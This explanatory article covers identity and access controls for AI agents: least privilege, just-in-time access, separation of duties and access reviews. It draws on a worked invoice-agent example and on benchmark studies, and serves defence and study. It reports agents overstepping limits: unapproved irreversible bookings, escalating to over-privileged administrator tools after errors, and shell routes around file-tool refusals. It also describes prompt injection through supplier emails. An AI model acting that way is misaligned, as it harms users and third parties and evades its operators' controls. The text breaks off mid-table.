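# Do access reviews and least privilege work for AI agent identities?

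## Agent identities and how their access is controlled

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that controls who may do what in an organisation's systems. Most of its routines developed around employees. A new accountant receives an account with the rights that accounting work requires, a manager reviews those rights once or twice a year, and the company closes the account when the accountant leaves. Programs have long had accounts too, for jobs such as nightly backups. Specialists call any account, key or token that belongs to software a non-human identity.

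An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal, given in ordinary language, by operating other software such as mail systems, databases and payment platforms. Its agent identity is the account or credential by which those systems recognise it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends extending existing controls to these identities, but acknowledges that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

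### From the model to the outside system

A language model produces only text, so an ordinary program, often called the host, carries out the actions the model requests. The host sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The host runs the call by contacting the outside service and presenting a credential (a password, a key or a signed token), then sends the service's response back to the model. The model can then make more calls before it returns a final answer.

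*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. Reading an email and sending money are both tool calls, and both need somebody's authority, though the stakes differ.

A tool call must pass two checks before it takes effect. Authentication establishes which identity sent the request, and authorisation determines whether that identity may perform the requested action. Surapani and colleagues insist on keeping the model out of authorisation. They treat its output as a proposal that another component must allow or refuse. This happens at an enforcement point, which can be in the host, in the service itself, or in a gateway between them.

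In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized manufacturer runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, matches each invoice to a purchase order, edits a supplier's bank details when the supplier changes banks, and releases payments. One morning a packaging firm emails a bill for €4,200. The model calls the mail tool to read the message, calls the order database and finds an order for the same goods at the same price, looks up the firm's account number in the supplier register, and calls the payment system to release the money. If the email also includes a notice that the firm has changed banks, the model makes one more call to overwrite the account number before releasing the payment.

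The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a very similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every step.

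### Whose identity the agent uses

The credential determines most of what a service's operators can later find out about a request. Agents commonly hold one of three sorts.

The cleanest arrangement is to give the agent its own account. The payment system's log then reads something like "invoice-agent released payment 4711", and the company can suspend that account without disturbing anyone else's work. But the log doesn't show which person, if any, the agent acted for. Surapani and colleagues point out that workload identities, which are credentials that authenticate a running program, have the same gap, because the service still needs to know whether the program is working for a specific user or task. The gap matters a great deal for an assistant that serves forty managers with different access rights, but hardly at all for an agent that works through a shared mailbox overnight.

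An agent can also act with a user's delegated authority. The user signs in and approves the arrangement, and a server issues a token that lets the agent act for that user within stated limits and for a limited time. The usual standard for this is OAuth. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used convention for connecting models to tools, follows the draft of OAuth 2.1 as its primary way of authorising an agent's access. In a well-designed system, the log then records both the agent and the user, such as "invoice agent, on behalf of M. Okafor in accounts". But the limits, called scopes, tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope named "email.send", which doesn't specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. Similarly, a token that allows the agent to release payments for Okafor covers fraudulent invoices as well as real ones.

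Delegation in this sense differs from lending the agent a login. Some users give the agent their own password, or run it on a laptop under their own account, and the service's log then shows only the user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, describes handing over personal and company credentials as a common pattern. The organisation then loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action, which is serious where money changes hands.

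The third sort of credential is a shared key, a fixed string of characters that several programs keep in their configuration files. When a log records that the key was used, the user could have been the invoice agent, another agent, a contractor's test script or a thief. NIST points out that such keys prove no identity and usually give access to the whole service. Withdrawing the key stops every program that relies on it, and Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 warns that shared secrets make revocation slow and incomplete. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and hence "the unit of accountability". It has a separate term, protection group, for a principal that several individuals use. Actions taken with a shared key can be traced only as far as such a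 group.

Real deployments often mix these arrangements without anyone deciding to. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say whether an agent acts under its own identity, under a user's delegated scope or under both, and that this becomes clear during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it. It recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a stated purpose and a named owner who answers for the identity and its permissions. The manufacturer in the example has followed this advice by giving its invoice agent its own account and making the head of accounts payable the owner.

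### Permissions and four controls on them

A permission, which identity teams also call an "entitlement", is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource. Reading supplier records and editing them are two permissions; Saltzer and Schroeder already distinguished reading from writing in this way. The invoice agent needs six permissions: to read the mailbox, read purchase orders, mark invoices as matched, read supplier records, edit bank details and release payments. If it can also read the payroll because somebody gave it the finance department's standard role, that permission is excessive, because the agent doesn't need it.

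Least privilege is the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that when fewer programs are privileged, investigators have less to audit after a misuse. They offered all their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a breach of one is a reason to look more closely at the design.

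Least privilege limits which permissions an identity has, and just-in-time privilege limits how long it has them. A standing privilege is a permission that an identity holds all the time, even when the permission is not in use. Under a just-in-time scheme, the system grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends or a time limit expires. For example, the invoice agent might be able to edit bank details only for ten minutes after a supplier requests a change. Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's identity stable and making only the extra permissions temporary. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent.

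Separation of duties means that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive process. Accounts departments applied this rule long before computers. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details does not also approve the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar technical mechanism, a lock that needs two keys, and cited bank safe-deposit boxes. If separate parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The invoice agent as described breaks the rule because it edits account numbers and then pays into those accounts.

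The last control, the access review (also called recertification), checks permissions after they have been granted. At set intervals, a responsible person goes through each identity's permissions and keeps or revokes each one. For example, the head of accounts payable might receive a quarterly list of the agent's permissions, perhaps with the date each was last used, and buttons to approve or revoke each one. Reviews exist because permissions accumulate. Microsoft describes how this typically happens. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the workflow expands to include fixing the faults the agent finds, someone grants more write access than the new work needs, and nobody reconsiders it later. Approving permissions in a review without examining them is called rubber-stamping.

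### How an agent differs from a service account

A service account is the identity an ordinary program uses, and companies have applied all four controls to service accounts for years. NIST argues in its post that the main problems with agent identities, such as shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad roles, have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right for the credentials themselves, but the harder problem with agents is what happens after a credential grants access.

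A conventional service account belongs to a program whose steps a developer wrote down, so someone can read the code and list the permissions it uses. Surapani and colleagues contrast such a program with an agent, which translates a goal into calls, selects tools while it runs, and uses the results of earlier calls to make later choices. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare the agent with a phone app, whose developer picks the permissions in advance and whose code an analyst can check against them. For an agent, the only basis for setting permissions is a sentence from the user. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in the comment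 box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the least set of privileges changes, because the agent no longer needs permission to write.

What the agent does also depends on text it reads while working, not only on the user's sentence. In the same GitLab example, the agent may read that issue 745 depends on another issue, open that one too, and return a better summary. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as useful behaviour, but also as the mechanism that prompt injection exploits, in which text the agent reads leads it to use a valid credential for someone else's purpose. They distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. That distinction can be hard to draw for the invoice agent, because its job includes acting on emails that announce new bank details, and a fraudster's email looks much the same.

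An agent can act in unforeseen ways even without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant in an Australian gym-booking system. The assistant made unapproved modifications so it could book classes beyond the permitted timeframe, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. These actions achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved them and the agent could not undo them. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can use the permissions available to it in harmful ways while carrying out an innocent request.

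An agent can also become able to do more without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments because somebody connected another tool. They would require new approval for each addition.

An excessive permission held by a fixed script mostly goes unused until someone rewrites the script or steals the credential. An agent might use any permission it holds, depending on its task and the text it reads. This makes least privilege more valuable for agents than for scripts, but also harder to apply, because nobody can tell which permissions an agent needs by reading its code.

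### Three yardsticks

Vendors and standards bodies recommend these controls far more often than anyone measures whether they work. "Work" can mean several things, but three quantities cover most of what an organisation would want to know. The figures below are for the invented manufacturer.

The first measure is the share of excessive permissions that a control removes. Suppose the invoice agent got 30 permissions from the finance role but needs only 6. A review that revokes 18 of the 24 excessive permissions has removed 75% of them. The measure is simple, but it requires knowing which permissions the agent needs. It also gives the right to read the canteen budget the same weight as the right to export the payroll.

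The second yardstick is the worst harm the agent could still do with its remaining permissions if it erred or followed instructions in a fraudster's text. Suppose the payment system allows the agent 40 payments a day of at most €10,000 each, and staff reconcile the bank account every five working days. A fraud that nobody notices before the reconciliation could cost 40 × €10,000 × 5, or €2 million. Revoking all 24 excessive permissions would not reduce this figure, because the theft requires only the rights to edit bank details and release payments, and the agent needs both. A control can therefore score 100% on the first yardstick without reducing the possible harm. Microsoft advises analysing permissions in aggregate for the same reason, since the serious risk often comes from a combination of roles that are each reasonable.

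The third yardstick is the legitimate work that a control blocks or delays. Without it, switching the agent off would count as the best control. Halving the payment ceiling to €5,000 would halve the reachable loss to €1 million, but if 12 of the week's 200 genuine invoices exceed €5,000, 6% of them would have to wait for a person. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access, which improves task performance, and restricting its access, as least privilege requires.

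Blocking work can also weaken security. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavyweight governance leads staff to create agents in secret, run them on borrowed keys and leave them off the register. Strict controls on registered agents may therefore increase the harm that unregistered agents can do.

### What approval rates leave open

Access reviews and approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse a single action, both depend on somebody paying attention. Critics often point to the approval rate, arguing that if reviewers keep 98% of the permissions they review, they can't be paying attention.

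That doesn't follow. Take a review of 1,000 permissions of which 980 are sound and 20 are excessive. A perfect reviewer keeps the 980, revokes the 20, and has an approval rate of 98%. A second reviewer, who revokes 20 lines at random to look diligent, has the same approval rate and on average catches fewer than one of the 20 excessive permissions. More generally, let $b$ be the share of unsound items, $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of sound items that the reviewer revokes by mistake. The approval rate is then

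$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-d).$$

An organisation that records only $A$ has one equation and three unknowns. When $b$ is small, moreover, the term with $d$ in it barely affects the total: at $b = 0.02$ and $f = 0$, the whole distance between catching everything and catching nothing is two percentage points. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with excellent reviewing and with none. (A low one proves little too, since the reviewer may be revoking permissions that people need.)

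A test with planted errors measures $d$ directly. The organisation inserts items that it knows to be wrong, such as a line giving the invoice agent the right to delete personnel files, and counts how many the reviewer revokes. Ten such items can be enough to identify a poor reviewer. A reviewer who catches each error with a probability of one half, independently of the others, would miss all ten about once in a thousand tests, so a reviewer who misses all ten almost certainly has a lower probability of catching errors. The test should also count how many items known to be sound the reviewer revokes, which gives an estimate of $f$, because a reviewer who revokes everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

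A reviewer who repeatedly approves planted permissions that are obviously excessive has very probably not read the list. Missing a subtle excess calls for a different remedy, because the reviewer may have read the line carefully but lacked the information to judge it. Reviewers tend to look harder when they know they are being tested, so the planted lines have to appear in the ordinary quarterly list. They should exist only on that list, with no live permission behind them, so that a missed one does not leave the agent with access it should not have.

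## Choosing the permissions an agent needs

A reviewer can recognise an excessive permission only if somebody has already worked out what the agent needs. Listing the invoice agent's six permissions helps, but "release payments" doesn't specify when the agent may pay, how much, or into which account. An organisation can set limits at five levels: the tools an agent sees, the calls it may make at a given moment, the inputs to those calls, the data that comes back, and the authority it hands to other agents.

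### Working through the five levels

The procedure starts with the agent's tasks, which for the invoice agent are of two types. To pay an invoice, it reads the message, reads the purchase order, marks the invoice as matched, reads the supplier's record and releases the payment. To change a supplier's bank details, it reads the message, reads the supplier's record and edits the account number. Whoever sets up the agent then limits each of these calls.

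The first step is to limit the agent's tool list. Suppose the company's mail connector offers twelve tools, including ones that send, forward and delete messages, but the agent needs only the one that reads them. The host should leave the other eleven off the list it sends to the model. The agent's account should also lack the permissions those tools use, because hiding a tool doesn't change what the account is allowed to do. For example, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which reports experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, describes how access checks in these agents sit inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refuses can still go through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

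The next level restricts when the agent can use each permission. The agent can release a payment only after the order database confirms a match for that invoice, and it can edit an account number only after someone in accounts has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. When the agent opens a new message, it can therefore only read.

Limits on inputs matter most for payments, but OAuth's coarse scopes do not provide them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth grants the whole "transfer" operation, not just a transfer of $100 to Bob. For the invoice agent, the amount must match the order and stay under €10,000, and the account number must come from the supplier register, never from the email. The account number rule protects against more fraud than the ceiling does, because it stops a forged invoice for a plausible sum if the invoice asks for payment into a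 new account. The phone call matters because the rule fails if the fraudster first gets the register changed.

The fourth level limits what a permitted call returns. A supplier lookup should return one supplier's name, account number and payment terms. If it can return all 3,000 records at once, a single manipulated run can expose every supplier's bank details. Data could leave through a payment reference, which is free text that the recipient can read, even though the agent has no tool for sending mail.

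Finally, an agent may pass part of a job to a sub-agent, a second run of a model with its own instructions. The invoice agent might use one to extract the amount and order number from PDF attachments. This sub-agent constantly handles text from outsiders, and it only needs permission to read one attachment at a time. The default permissions are usually much broader. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, which here would let the PDF reader release payments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies a related gap in current coding agents, which is that a single policy for a whole task cannot give two agents different authority.

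### Showing only the tools for the next step

Setting the first two levels by hand for every step becomes tedious once an agent has dozens of tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a program that automates this. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool also requires an authorisation fact that only a trusted step can supply. For example, the tool that transfers funds requires a confirmed payment, a fact that a separate confirmation tool has to supply. Before each step, the program searches for the most efficient chain of tools from the current state to the goal. It shows the model only the tools at the front of that chain, and it withholds any risky tool until the authorisation fact is present.

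Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 tools for calendars, email and files, on 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked attractive before the agent was authorised to use it. They replaced the language model with a simple program that follows any injected instruction if the necessary tool is visible, which is the worst case for a defence.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Injected attacks that succeeded |
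|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| The next in the chain | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next in the chain, after the authorisation check | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all four arrangements. The keyword filter removed about 90% of the visible risk but stopped no attacks, because the tool an attacker wants often looks relevant. Tests with seven hosted language models then reproduced the 25% and 0% results.

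The same experiment shows how easily such a system can block legitimate work. The search penalises any chain that includes a risky tool, and the operator scales the penalty by choosing $\lambda$. A high-risk tool adds a penalty of $4\lambda$, equivalent to eight extra steps at $\lambda = 2$ but only two at $\lambda = 0.5$. At the lower setting, the search kept choosing shorter chains that included tools the authorisation check then withheld. Half of the tasks that required authorisation failed, and overall success fell to 89%.

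The protection also depends on who writes the contracts. Iyer and Babu's method does not prevent bad inputs to an authorised tool, and it fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation fact. In their benchmark, reading an email counts as a trusted step that confirms the recipient, assuming the fact comes from verified metadata and not from the email's text. A similar contract for the invoice agent would accept new bank details because the email came from the supplier's real address. A fraudster who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would pass that check.

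### Writing the list by hand

The limits for the invoice agent above came from someone who knew the process. Microsoft recommends this approach, building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or the organisation chart. It then suggests narrowing each role by resource (a particular site or workspace), by data (a collection or sensitivity label) and by operation (read, write, export or administer).

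This is manageable for two task types and six permissions, but much harder when choosing from a large provider's catalogue. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counted 23,852 methods (individual operations) across 517 Google services. Of the methods that require a scope, 46% accept more than one alternative, with a maximum of 73. Someone who picks a scope because its name sounds right may grant far more access than the method requires.

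### Deriving the list from usage logs

Another approach is to give the agent broad access for a while and then keep only the permissions it used. Amazon's cloud service offers a tool for this called IAM Access Analyzer. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) explains that the tool shows when a user last used each policy and can generate a narrower one from recent activity, but warns that the generated policy might be too strict.

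When an agent's permissions are chosen from a log of past use, how strict they are depends on how far back the log goes. Suppose an agent needs a permission at random times, on average once every $T$ days, and the log covers $W$ days. The chance that the log contains no use of the permission is $e^{-W/T}$.

| How often the agent needs the permission | 30-day log | 90-day log | 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
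| Every 10 days | 5% | 0.01% | about 0% |
| Every 90 days | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| *Time an obsolete permission stays on the list after its last use* | *30 days* | *90 days* | *365 days* |

If suppliers change banks about once a quarter, a policy based on a 30-day log will probably omit the right to edit bank details, and the next genuine request will fail. A one-year log would very likely include it. But if the company moves its purchase orders to a new database, a policy based on the one-year log will keep the agent's access to the old one for a year after anyone last needed it. No window length avoids both errors. The formula overestimates the chance of missing work with a fixed date, such as closing the annual accounts, because the organisation can choose a log that covers that date.

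A sensible compromise is to use a long log to find candidates for removal, and to ask the agent's owner about rarely used permissions before removing them. The owner may know that the agent will need one of them in December.

Logs also record what an agent did, not what its task required, so they are better evidence for removing permissions than for keeping them. If the invoice agent once consulted the payroll for no good reason, or exported the supplier register because of instructions in an email, a policy generated from the log would make that access permanent. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that an agent can pick a more powerful tool than it needs from those it may use.

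*The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses logs more cautiously. When the logs show that the permissions for a type of task are too broad or too narrow, the system proposes a change for review. An approved change applies only to future tasks, so an agent can't widen its access in the middle of a job by repeatedly attempting actions that the policy forbids.

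### Computing the list from a permission hierarchy

A new agent has no log, but its provider's documentation lists which methods each scope authorises. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to calculate the permissions for a task. Before any task arrives, it arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if the second authorises every method that the first does. Scope names are a poor guide to this hierarchy. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, Mail.Read is not a subset of Mail.ReadWrite, despite their names.

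When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope works out which scopes the plan requires. It might seem enough to take the narrowest scope for each call and add them up. This does not always give the smallest total, because a call can have suitable scopes in several branches of the hierarchy. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods do. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each option is either taken or left. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the system grants scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $C_i$ be the set of scopes that authorise call $i$. The solver minimises

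$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

The solver weights each scope by the number of methods it authorises. If two calls each have a narrow scope with five methods, and one scope with eight methods covers both, the solver picks the single scope because 8 is less than 5 + 5. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes those at 1 and looks for the smallest addition.

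Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. A model wrote the test requests, which ranged from a single call to jobs spanning three applications. Each of the five received the plan and the full table of methods and scopes, and had to choose the smallest sufficient set of scopes. The three proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) matched the solver on 70–83% of requests, and the two open-weight models on 20–34%.

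The proprietary models usually erred by granting too much. They seldom granted too little, except on Outlook mail and calendar jobs with several calls, where confusing scope names led them to omit permissions that the plan required. On jobs across several applications, GPT 5's choices authorised 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, Claude Sonnet 4.5's authorised 1.47 times as many, and those of the open-weight Qwen3-30B authorised 2.19 times as many. The open-weight models also chose many more permission sets that would have made the task fail. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The solver's score is perfect by definition, because Zhu and colleagues used its answers as the standard.

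Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that similarly allowed it to modify and delete files.

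MiniScope has two limits. It calculates the smallest grant for the agent's plan, but that plan comes from a model that may have read a malicious email. If the email causes the agent to add a deletion, the solver finds the smallest scope that permits deleting, and a person has to notice that the request is odd. MiniScope also works only at the level of scopes, so an invoice agent with permission to release payments could pay the wrong account without exceeding its grant.

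### When there is no single smallest set

Xu raises the more basic problem that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets can each be enough for the task, with neither containing the other and no permission that could be removed from either. Xu looked for such cases using tasks built from the structure of Microsoft's and Google's published authorisation tables. They occurred in about 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. The rates could be quite different for the tasks that deployed agents perform.

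For example, either of two scopes lets an agent read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One authorises 286 methods, of which 144 change something. The other, a read-only scope for Google's cloud, authorises 565 methods across more services, of which 61 change something. A company worried about leaks would prefer the first, and one worried about tampering would prefer the second. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose the first without reporting that there was an alternative.

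One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel authorises 6 operations, while another authorises 265. Microsoft assigns most Graph permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the alternatives for a task often have the same level. For one administrative task, a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where the service accepts requests) and another that reaches 355 both have level 4. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right, provided the list is short and states what each option could change.

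### Asking a model to write the list

MiniScope's comparison gave the models a finished plan. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, set a harder problem, in which the model has to work out what the task will involve. Their benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic tasks on a computer's command line. Given the instruction and the environment, the model writes a policy that says which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct answers, and automatic checks test whether the task still works under the policy and whether an attack succeeds. (*Beyond OAuth* (2026) introduces an unrelated benchmark with the same name.)

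Frontier models often wrote policies that omitted files the task required and also granted access to sensitive files the task never used. With longer reasoning, each model still made errors, but more consistently of one kind. Some settled on broad policies that left files exposed, and others on tight policies that broke the task.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two stages. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry for relevance and sensitivity. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

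Models are much better at choosing from a list of sufficient grants. When Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was better on at least one of Xu's four risk measures and no worse on the others. The tasks and models differ from those in AuthBench, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a solver could generate the sufficient grants and a model or a person could choose among them.

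### What too few permissions cost

An agent that lacks a permission should stop so that someone can add it, but the agents in *Permission Denied* (2026) seldom stopped early. They tended to keep working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The study tested twelve combinations of a model and its host program on 89 command-line tasks, with three trials of each, under three levels of restriction based on common company settings. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%, even though the researchers had checked that the tasks were still solvable.

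The study measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much they improved security, so it can't show whether the policies were worthwhile. It does show that whoever sets permissions should test the agent on its normal work, including rare tasks, before it goes live. The invoice agent should also have an explicit way to tell its owner when it lacks permission to do something, so that it doesn't look for a way around the restriction.

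### One agent with many tasks

All four methods can produce a good list of permissions for one task. The main difficulty is that an agent usually uses one account for many tasks, so during each task it holds the permissions required for all of them.

Suppose an office agent handles 40 types of task, each of which needs 3 permissions. Some tasks share permissions, so together they need 60. If $N_i$ is the set that task $i$ needs and $U$ is the union of all these sets, the number of spare permissions during task $i$ is

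$$|U| - |N_i| = 60 - 3 = 57.$$

So at any moment, the agent doesn't need 95% of its 60 permissions. But none of them is excessive in the usual sense, because the agent needs each one for some part of its work. A perfect access review would remove none of them, and a log would show that the agent had used all 60.

Dividing the work among several agents reduces the number of spare permissions. Four agents with ten task types each would need 15 permissions per agent if tasks that share permissions stay together, leaving 12 spare during each task. If the tasks are divided carelessly, each agent could need as many as 30, leaving 27 spare. The company must also maintain four identities instead of one. Alternatively, it can keep one agent and grant permissions for each task as it begins.

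Which spare permissions an agent has can matter more than how many it has. While the invoice agent changes bank details, it has three spare permissions, including the right to release payments. While it pays an invoice, its only spare permission is the right to edit bank details. A theft requires both rights, and the combined account has them all day, although neither task needs both. Separate accounts for the two tasks would keep a single run from using both rights, but would not stop a slower fraud in which the agent that edits bank details accepts false ones and the payment agent later pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account.

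### Agents that inherit a person's access

The union problem is worse when an agent uses an employee's account, because the account has permissions for everything the employee might have to do. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) tries to measure how many permissions go unused, based on 2.4 million users of business applications over 90 days. The users had 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each, and used less than 4% of them. More than a third of users had permissions that could cause irreversible damage.

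Oso sells authorisation software, including a product for agents, so it has an interest in a striking result. The data comes from its own customers, who may not represent companies in general. Oso presents the 4% as a finding about workers, but its definition of a user also includes services and AI agents. The 90-day period causes the same problem as a short log. By the formula above, a permission that someone needs once a year has a 78% chance of looking unused.

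Oso's method understates the surplus because it counts a permission as an action on a type of resource. A salesperson who can read 500 sales records and opens one has used 100% of that permission. The 4% figure therefore does not reflect how many records an agent could read with the same account.

Independent evidence from cloud computing also shows widespread excess permissions, but to a less extreme degree. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 real serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of them, and 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could allow a program to gain further privileges. These figures count applications, while Oso counts permissions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, slightly more than half of the applications had no excess, which would be surprising if software accounts had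 as many unneeded permissions as Oso's figure suggests people's accounts do. It is easier to choose permissions for a program with a fixed job than for an employee whose work changes from week to week, and a general-purpose agent is like the employee in this respect.

An organisation that lends an agent a person's account therefore gives it many permissions it doesn't need, without knowing how many. If the invoice agent ran under the account of the head of accounts payable, it might also be able to approve new suppliers, raise payment limits and read salary data. Starting from an empty account and adding the six permissions takes more work at first, but mistakes are easier to find because a missing permission causes an error message, whereas a surplus one goes unnoticed until somebody misuses it.

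## Enforcing the limits at each tool call

A list of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it. The easiest option is to rely on the agent itself, by telling it to use the least powerful tool that will do the job.

### Whether agents limit themselves

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives a model one task and six tools. Three of the tools have narrow permissions, and the other three do the same job with much broader ones. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit an ordinary enrolment request or use an administrator's command that skips the usual checks. Two models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six tools in a scenario can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs the broader permissions.

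The benchmark defines an over-privileged choice formally. Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $U_i$ be the set of tools that are sufficient for the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing tool $h$ at that step is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t \in U_i \ \text{ such that } \ p(t) < p(h),$$

or in other words, if a weaker tool might still have worked. The agent has five turns, and its score is the share of scenarios in which it makes at least one such choice. To make the test harder, the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. A second call succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately.

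Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Size alone did not solve the problem, since Qwen3.5-397B is about fifty times larger than Qwen3-8B and still had a rate of about 33%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

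Most of this behaviour is a reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 of them, and turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and two in 35. When Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test on two Qwen models with the errors removed, the models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. For the invoice agent, the risk would come when the payment system times out and the agent's account also allows "urgent" payments that skip the order match.

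The benchmark's score also understates the problem. It doesn't penalize an agent for using a powerful tool after trying all three ordinary ones, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios, but Parkinson and colleagues found that it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

### Instructions, training and labels

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing low-privilege tools for harmless ones seem to be separate skills.

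Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. But the training environment used the same pattern as the benchmark, in which an ordinary tool fails once and then works. Some of the improvement may come from learning that retrying works in this simulator, while real tools sometimes stay broken.

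In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tried the simpler approach of telling the model how powerful each tool is. They labeled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They tested eight models with the labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege, with both, and with neither. In a fifth condition, the labels gave irrelevant information about response times, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the pattern.

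| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
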